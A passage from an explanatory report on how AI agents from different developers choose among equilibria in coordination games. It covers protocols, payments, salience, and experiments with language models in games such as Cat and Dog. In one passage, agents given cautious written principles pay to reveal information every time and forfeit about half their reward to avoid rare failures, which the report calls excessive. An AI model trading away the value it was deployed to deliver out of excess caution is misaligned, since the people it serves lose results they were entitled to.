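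Other features of the protocol suit office software better than robots that have only three seconds. By default, a request for a task does not return until the task ends or needs further input, and Ghumare warns that this can make calls time out. Under the specification, developers should not rely on messages to deliver critical information, because a client that loses its connection may miss some. The data company Eon, in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, reports that A2A doesn't carry the identity of the person who made a request. A rule that ranked agents by whom they serve would need that information added.

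Many organisations endorse the A2A protocol, but fewer seem to use it. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) counts more than 150 backers and lists built-in support in the cloud services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 305 members by late October. In November, however, Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) reported that only 5 of 22 AI firms used A2A. A selection rule published as an extension would therefore at first reach only some of the agents that need it.

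### Combining talk with a rule

Communication and a selection rule can compensate for each other's weaknesses. For example, agents can use messages to agree on the game and then apply the rule. Each agent sends its payoffs, then both round all the payoffs in the same way and compute a short fingerprint of the resulting table. If the fingerprints match, the agents have the same input for the rule. If they don't, both agents fall back on a fixed convention such as keeping left. This removes honest disagreements about measurements but not the incentive to misreport, so it suits the corridor better than the battle of the sexes.

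Alternatively, agents can negotiate first and use the rule only if they fail to agree. The rule then affects the negotiation even when nobody applies it. If the default in the battle of the sexes is the mixed equilibrium, which gives each agent 0.75, both gain by agreeing to toss a coin. If the default is A, the first agent already gets 3 and has no reason to accept a coin toss that gives it 2 on average. Developers who choose a default therefore also choose which agent has the stronger bargaining position, much as they do when they set the fallback for safe Pareto improvements.

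A default can still allow useful exceptions. In the tunnel, suppose the lower-ranked vehicle is carrying blood to a hospital, so its payoff from waiting is −20 instead of −1. If vehicles could claim priority for free, every vehicle would claim to be carrying blood. Suppose instead that a vehicle must pay the other to go first. The vehicle carrying blood gains 21 by going first and the other loses 2 by waiting, so any payment between 2 and 21 leaves both better off. A vehicle with an ordinary load gains only 2 by going first, so it has no reason to pay more than 2.

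Payments can also answer Aumann's objection. Suppose both robots in the crate game promise to go to the crate, and each leaves a deposit with a third party. A robot that breaks its promise while its partner keeps it must pay the partner 1.5.

| | Second robot: crate | Second robot: parcels |
|---|---|---|
| First robot: crate | 4, 4 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| First robot: parcels | 1.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

A robot that plans to carry parcels now does better if its partner does the same, getting 2 instead of 1.5. It no longer gains by falsely promising to go to the crate, so the promise becomes self-signaling. Going to the crate is also much less risky, because it is now the better choice whenever the partner is more than ⅙ likely to go, and the threshold used to be ⅔. The crate equilibrium is now risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant, so the 1988 and 1995 versions of Harsanyi's theory both select it.

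## Tests of shared rules with language-model agents

A language model can read a rule in its instructions, so developers could share one without retraining their agents. Most experiments so far have tested how well models coordinate without such a rule when they first meet. Hayler and colleagues ran some of the most detailed of these experiments, and also tested a short text that developers could agree to put in every agent's instructions.

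### Cat and Dog

The study used two kinds of agent. A text agent receives a description of the game, its role and the moves so far, and replies with one action at a time. A code agent writes a program for both roles before the game, and the researchers then have one agent's program play the first role and another's play the second.

The most detailed results come from a version of Cat and Dog, the game that illustrated off-belief learning. Alice can signal an animal to Bob with a light, or take a penalty to show it to him. In this version, she shows it by removing a wall, the penalty is 5 instead of the original 3, and Bob gets 0.5 instead of 1 for declining to guess.

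The agents score 10 if both use a code such as "on means cat" and lose 10 if Bob uses the opposite one. If Alice removes the wall instead, they score 10 − 5 = 5 with any partner that can recognise a cat. If Alice thinks Bob uses her code with probability *p* and the opposite code otherwise, the expected score from using the light is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10. She should use the light only if *p* is above ¾.

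Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that there was no reason to prefer either code and that removing the wall was safe. It still chose "on means cat", reasoning that action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, thought "on means dog" was the natural convention, and the pair lost 10.

Code agents had the same problem. Five models each wrote six programs for the game. The table gives the average payoff when a program played both roles, when it played against another program written by the same model, and when it played against programs written by other models.

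| Model | With itself | Same model, another program | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |

The middle column is based on only three pairs of programs per model, so its exact values mean little. But a developer that tested Gemini 3 Pro's programs only against each other would have found nothing wrong.

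Each model faced the same position a hundred times. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so Bob could not learn from the light which animal it was. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall as Alice and declined to guess from the light as Bob. Both are weaker than the leading models at mathematics and coding.

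Two models, each paired with a copy of itself, also played all nine of the study's main environments as text agents. The table shows how often each pair failed, meaning its shared reward was at or below that environment's threshold.

| Environment | What the agents have to do | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Signal or reveal an animal | 53% | 9% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Play ten rounds of a similar game, in which a code can develop | 4% | 16% |
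| Permuted signals | The same, but Alice can't see which signal her button sends | 8% | 14% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a card, with one best code | 23% | 10% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Signal a card, with two equally good codes | 21% | 20% |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it | 14% | 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Change places where there is room for one | 0% | 2% |
| Matrix Game | Pick a row and a column that pay off together | 34% | 22% |
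| Permuted Levers | Pull the same lever, though each agent has its own numbering | 2% | 2% |

Both models failed often in seven of the nine scenarios, even though each was paired with a copy of itself. In the other two, a mismatch does little harm and the agents can try again. The tunnel scenario is based on a 2024 video in which two Waymo cars meet at a narrow passage and each tries to let the other go first.

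### Wording, language and reasoning

Rewording the description of Cat and Dog changed how the agents played, although the payoffs stayed the same. When the signals became a red and a blue light, OpenAI's GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think did so less often. Qwen3-14B more often ended the game for a payoff of 1, and did so even more often when the researchers translated the description into German. A program that solved the game from its payoffs would give the same answer in all three versions, as long as the agent had extracted the payoffs correctly.

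Many code agents tried to base a code on alphabetical order. Some paired "cat" with "on" and "dog" with "off", although "off" comes first alphabetically. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which made "off" mean cat. Translation can also reverse alphabetical order. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). The order of the words for on and off, *an* and *aus*, also reverses, so a correct alphabetical pairing would survive this translation by luck.

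*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests based on game theory, includes a similar case. Two hospitals have to choose the same system from two equally good options, Alpha and Beta. The model chose Alpha because it came first in the alphabet and in the description. If the other hospital's description had listed Beta first, the two cues would have conflicted.

Labels can also help agents coordinate. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, code agents from different models averaged 9.53 out of 10 because they independently paired action A with card 1 and action C with card 2. A method that ignored labels would have taken the safe option, worth 8. In the original Tiny Hanabi, the opposite pairing scores best, and the average fell to 6.48 because some agents chose the pairing with the best payoff and others chose the alphabetical one. Another game offered one lever that paid 1.01 and a slightly worse one marked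 with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the better lever, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the marked one in all six runs. Under a selection rule that put payoffs first, both would have chosen the better lever.

The text agents did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5 percent of cases, down from about 75 percent, and otherwise turned on the light regardless of the animal. It seems to have acted as if a copy would find the same code natural, but it had no consistent code of its own.

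More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort because it more often relied on a supposed convention that its partner did not share. Grok 4.1 Fast's score also fell, but by less than the margin of error. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low effort but removed it 74 percent of the time at high effort. Grok 4.5's rate rose from 26 to 49 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 11 percent, far below the older GPT-5.2.

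### Shared written principles

As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues propose that every developer add a "coordination-friendly definition", a few sentences of general advice, to its agents' instructions. Under the hand-written version, an agent should reject any plan that depends on an arbitrary convention. It should look for another plan if it could replace its signalling code with an equivalent one, or if two interchangeable players could swap the roles the plan gives them.

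A computer search produced the second version. GPT-5.4 wrote and edited candidate texts, and Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs for Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. A critic model revised the programs to follow each text, and the search kept the texts whose revised programs played best with one another. The winning text was about a third as long as the hand-written one. It advises agents to prefer actions that make sense under several ways a partner might read the situation, and to avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. The winning text worked better than the hand-written one when Grok 4.1 Fast was used as a text agent.

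The clearest success was in Cat and Dog. Four models from different developers played five games in each of the 16 combinations of roles. Without the principles, they averaged about 3.3 points, and some combinations lost points. With the hand-written principles, they earned 5 points in every game. Showing them examples of good play from three other games was much less reliable, and two combinations still averaged −1.

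The hand-written principles reduced failures in six of the nine environments for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But three of Grok's scores did not improve despite fewer failures.

| Environment | Failures, without and with principles | Average score, without and with principles |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53%, 0% | −0.75, 5.00 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 4%, 0% | 95.8, 50.0 |
| Brittle Bridge | 14%, 30% | −150, −16 |

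In Ad-Hoc Conventions, the agents could normally work out a code in the early rounds and use it in the rest. With the principles, they paid to reveal the answer every time, so they never failed but earned about half as much. At the bridge, each agent waited for the other to go first, so they were counted as failing more often but avoided collapses that cost 1,000. Grok failed less often in six environments, but its average score rose in only three of them. GPT-5.2 failed less often in five, and its average score rose in two of those.

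Hayler and colleagues prefer too much caution to brittle conventions. That is reasonable when a mistake is catastrophic, but in Ad-Hoc Conventions the agents gave up almost half their reward to avoid a 4 percent failure rate.

The principles had less effect on code agents. In Cat and Dog, they raised the average score between different models from −0.51 to 4.46 and led agents to choose the better lever over the red arrow. Elsewhere they did little to narrow the gap between scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, they lowered the average score with other models from 9.53 to 7.10, probably by discouraging the alphabetical code that had worked. In a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks, neither text improved text agents' scores.

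### Rejecting a plan and selecting one

Unlike a selection rule, the written principles only give an agent grounds for rejecting a plan it has already thought of. They don't compute an equilibrium or check that a plan is one, and they can leave an agent with several acceptable plans or none. Each model also has to judge for itself which conventions are arbitrary.

This is enough in Cat and Dog because removing the wall, like choosing red in the earlier colour game, is worse than the best plans but has no equally good counterpart. The corridor has no such option. Going left and going right are equally arbitrary, so the principles rule out both, but the robots still have to act. A label-free selection rule would at least have them toss a coin, and a rule with a shared ranking would send both left.

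A ranking would do better in Cat and Dog too. If a standard defined "on" as the animal whose English name comes first in the alphabet, both agents would earn 10 every time, twice what they earn under the principles. But they would have to recognise that the standard applied to their game, and use the same names for the animals and signals.

The principles have an advantage over a published code while few developers have adopted them. If Bob's developer has never heard of the standard, Alice still earns 5 by removing the wall, but she may lose 10 by following a published code. But all nine environments give both agents the same reward, so the results don't show whether an agent would follow the principles when they favoured its partner.

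### What stands out to a language model

Instead of avoiding arbitrary choices, agents could all look for the option that stands out most. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* tests whether language models agree about this. It represents salience as a function that gives every equilibrium a score of zero or more, and the focal point is the equilibrium with the highest score. Since nobody can observe these scores directly, the study measures how often choices match. If *mⱼ* of *n* players choose option *j*, the probability that two players picked at random made the same choice is

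Σ *mⱼ*(*mⱼ* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

Multiplying this by the number of options gives a score of about 1 for random choices. With five options, perfect agreement scores 5.

The researchers used 28 questions that an earlier study had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, such as choosing the same time of the week as a partner. They tested more than 20 models, mostly open-weight ones, and asked each question 90 times with the options in different orders. They also tried two sets of added instructions. One gave a priority order: choose an option that is unique in some way, then one that is extreme, then one that is central, and finally the only one that lacks some property. The other told the model that it and its human partner were both from the city where the people had been surveyed. The table shows the scores when players tried to match each other's choices, with models compared only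 within their own family.

| City and instructions | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, no extra instructions | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Amsterdam, priority order | | 2.17 | 2.08 |
| Amsterdam, local culture | | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, no extra instructions | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Nottingham, priority order | | 2.05 | 1.77 |
| Nottingham, local culture | | 2.66 | 2.31 |

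Of everything tested in these experiments, the priority order is closest to a selection rule written in words, and it lowered three of the four scores. One likely reason is that it does not determine a single answer. When people tried to guess a partner's choice among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, they mostly picked 2000, which stands apart from the others. Many models picked 1979, the only prime number. Both years are unique in some way, so agents could follow the rule and still choose differently.

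The cultural instructions worked better, particularly when local habits made one answer obvious. On the question about times of the week, models given these instructions nearly always chose Saturday night and scored 4.74 out of 5. But a culture can also suggest several answers. When asked to reason at length, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 from the list of years because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league then. More reasoning did not clearly improve results overall, and often ended with the model choosing the first option in a shuffled list.

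Agents from different firms would have a harder task than the table suggests. When the study pooled the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models and gave them no extra instructions, in Nottingham people coordinated clearly better than the models did.

The study also includes a game in which the players' interests differ. Two players sit at different squares of a board with several discs on it, and each says who should get each disc. If they name the same player, that player gets the disc's value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. With five discs, 32 of the 1,024 possible combinations of choices are equilibria, one for each way of dividing the discs.

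The researchers used students' recorded choices to calculate total payoffs over ten such games. Two students earned 51.5 between them, while GPT-oss-120B and a student earned about 61. A program that gave each disc to the nearer player earned 65.6 or 75.7 with a student, depending on which side it played. The program succeeded because many students already divided the discs by distance, even though they had not agreed to any rule.

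### Other games with several equilibria

No published experiment appears to have given agents from different developers the same selection rule, or a solver to apply it. The nearest is probably *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which adds equilibrium selection to teams of language models working on one task. Xie and colleagues argue that such teams often do badly because their agents expect to work together in different ways, for example by dividing the work or by debating it, and that more communication alone does not solve this.

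Xie and colleagues' method rewards each agent for keeping its choices somewhat random, as the high-entropy training described earlier does. If this reward is large enough compared with the agents' influence on one another, only one equilibrium remains. One version of the method steers existing models by adjusting their prompts, and another trains them further. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, the two versions improved accuracy over comparable methods by an average of 4.3 and 8.5 percentage points, respectively. But a single team designs all the agents, so rival firms could not use the method without sharing much more than a rule. Xie and colleagues treat the condition for a single equilibrium mainly as a design guide, because it may be too strict for large models.

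*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) turns the rating of models into a game and selects one equilibrium by following a path of gradually less random play, much like the limiting logit rule. In one game with 128 equilibria, the procedure selected the one that was least risky for players unsure which equilibrium the others had chosen. Only the evaluators used this procedure, not the models being rated.

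Training may also push models towards one equilibrium without an explicit rule. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned towards Nash equilibria tended to settle consistently on one when a game had several. Models trained separately by two firms could still settle on different equilibria.

Without any rule, early models often chose badly in coordination games such as the battle of the sexes, according to 2023 work cited in the survey *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (2025). *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested 13 models in single-round games without communication. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues told each model that the other player was running the same model, and rotated the action labels so that a habit of picking the first option would not look like coordination. Scores ran from −1 for the worst possible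 total payoff to 1 for the best, with 0 for the total payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium.

The two models accessed through their developers' services did well. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four, but only about half that in the battle of the sexes. Smaller open-weight models often succeeded when they had to choose the same action but failed when they had to choose different ones. Several scored below −0.5 in such games, and one scored −0.88 in the battle of the sexes.

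Identical agents need something to tell them apart to reliably choose different actions. Sinishaw and colleagues queried the two copies as Player 1 and Player 2, so the stronger models may have used those numbers as a ranking. In the paper's discussion, however, they describe the agents as having no player index to break the tie.

Coordination depends on agents' interests as well as their ability. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), models played a repeated battle of the sexes, and coordination dropped sharply when the researchers gave them selfish personalities. Telling a commercial agent to put its customer first might have a similar effect.

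*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compares 25 models from seven developers across 38 games, the largest such comparison across firms. Coordination rates ranged from 62 to 85 percent, whereas cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 percent. The similar coordination rates do not show that the models share conventions, because many games lasted five to twenty rounds and showed players their full history, so agents could adjust to each other after failing to coordinate at first.

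Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that, under certain assumptions, such adjustment eventually brings agents close to a Nash equilibrium of an endlessly repeated game if they learn from past play and respond sensibly to what they learn. The theorem does not identify which equilibrium they will approach, and it does not cover agents that meet only once. His experiments used one model playing against itself.

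### From small games to deployed agents

Failures in these games are more informative than successes because the agents knew the rules and payoffs. In the study by Hayler and colleagues, the agents were also told to coordinate well with independently developed partners. A deployed agent would usually have to work out the payoffs, under instructions written by a firm with its own interests. But it might also be able to send a message, look up its partner's habits or ask a person, which most of these tests did not allow.

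Many of the pairings also differ from a meeting between rival firms' agents. The failure rates for all nine environments come from two models, each playing copies of itself. The perfect result with written principles comes from five games per pairing in a single environment. All of those agents received identical principles, so the test shows what happens once everyone has adopted them, but not whether developers would adopt them.

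Most of the tested models are no longer current. The Llama and Qwen models in the salience study are several generations old, and by December 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had released stronger models than GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models may well do better, but wall removal fell from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, so developers can't assume this and would have to repeat the tests with each release.

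Existing tools would make it easy to test a selection rule directly. Researchers could give agents from several developers the same solver, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, and describe each encounter only in words. Each agent would write its own payoff table, run the solver and play the strategy it returns. Researchers could then compare the tables to see whether a failure to coordinate came from agents representing the game differently or from an agent ignoring the solver's answer.
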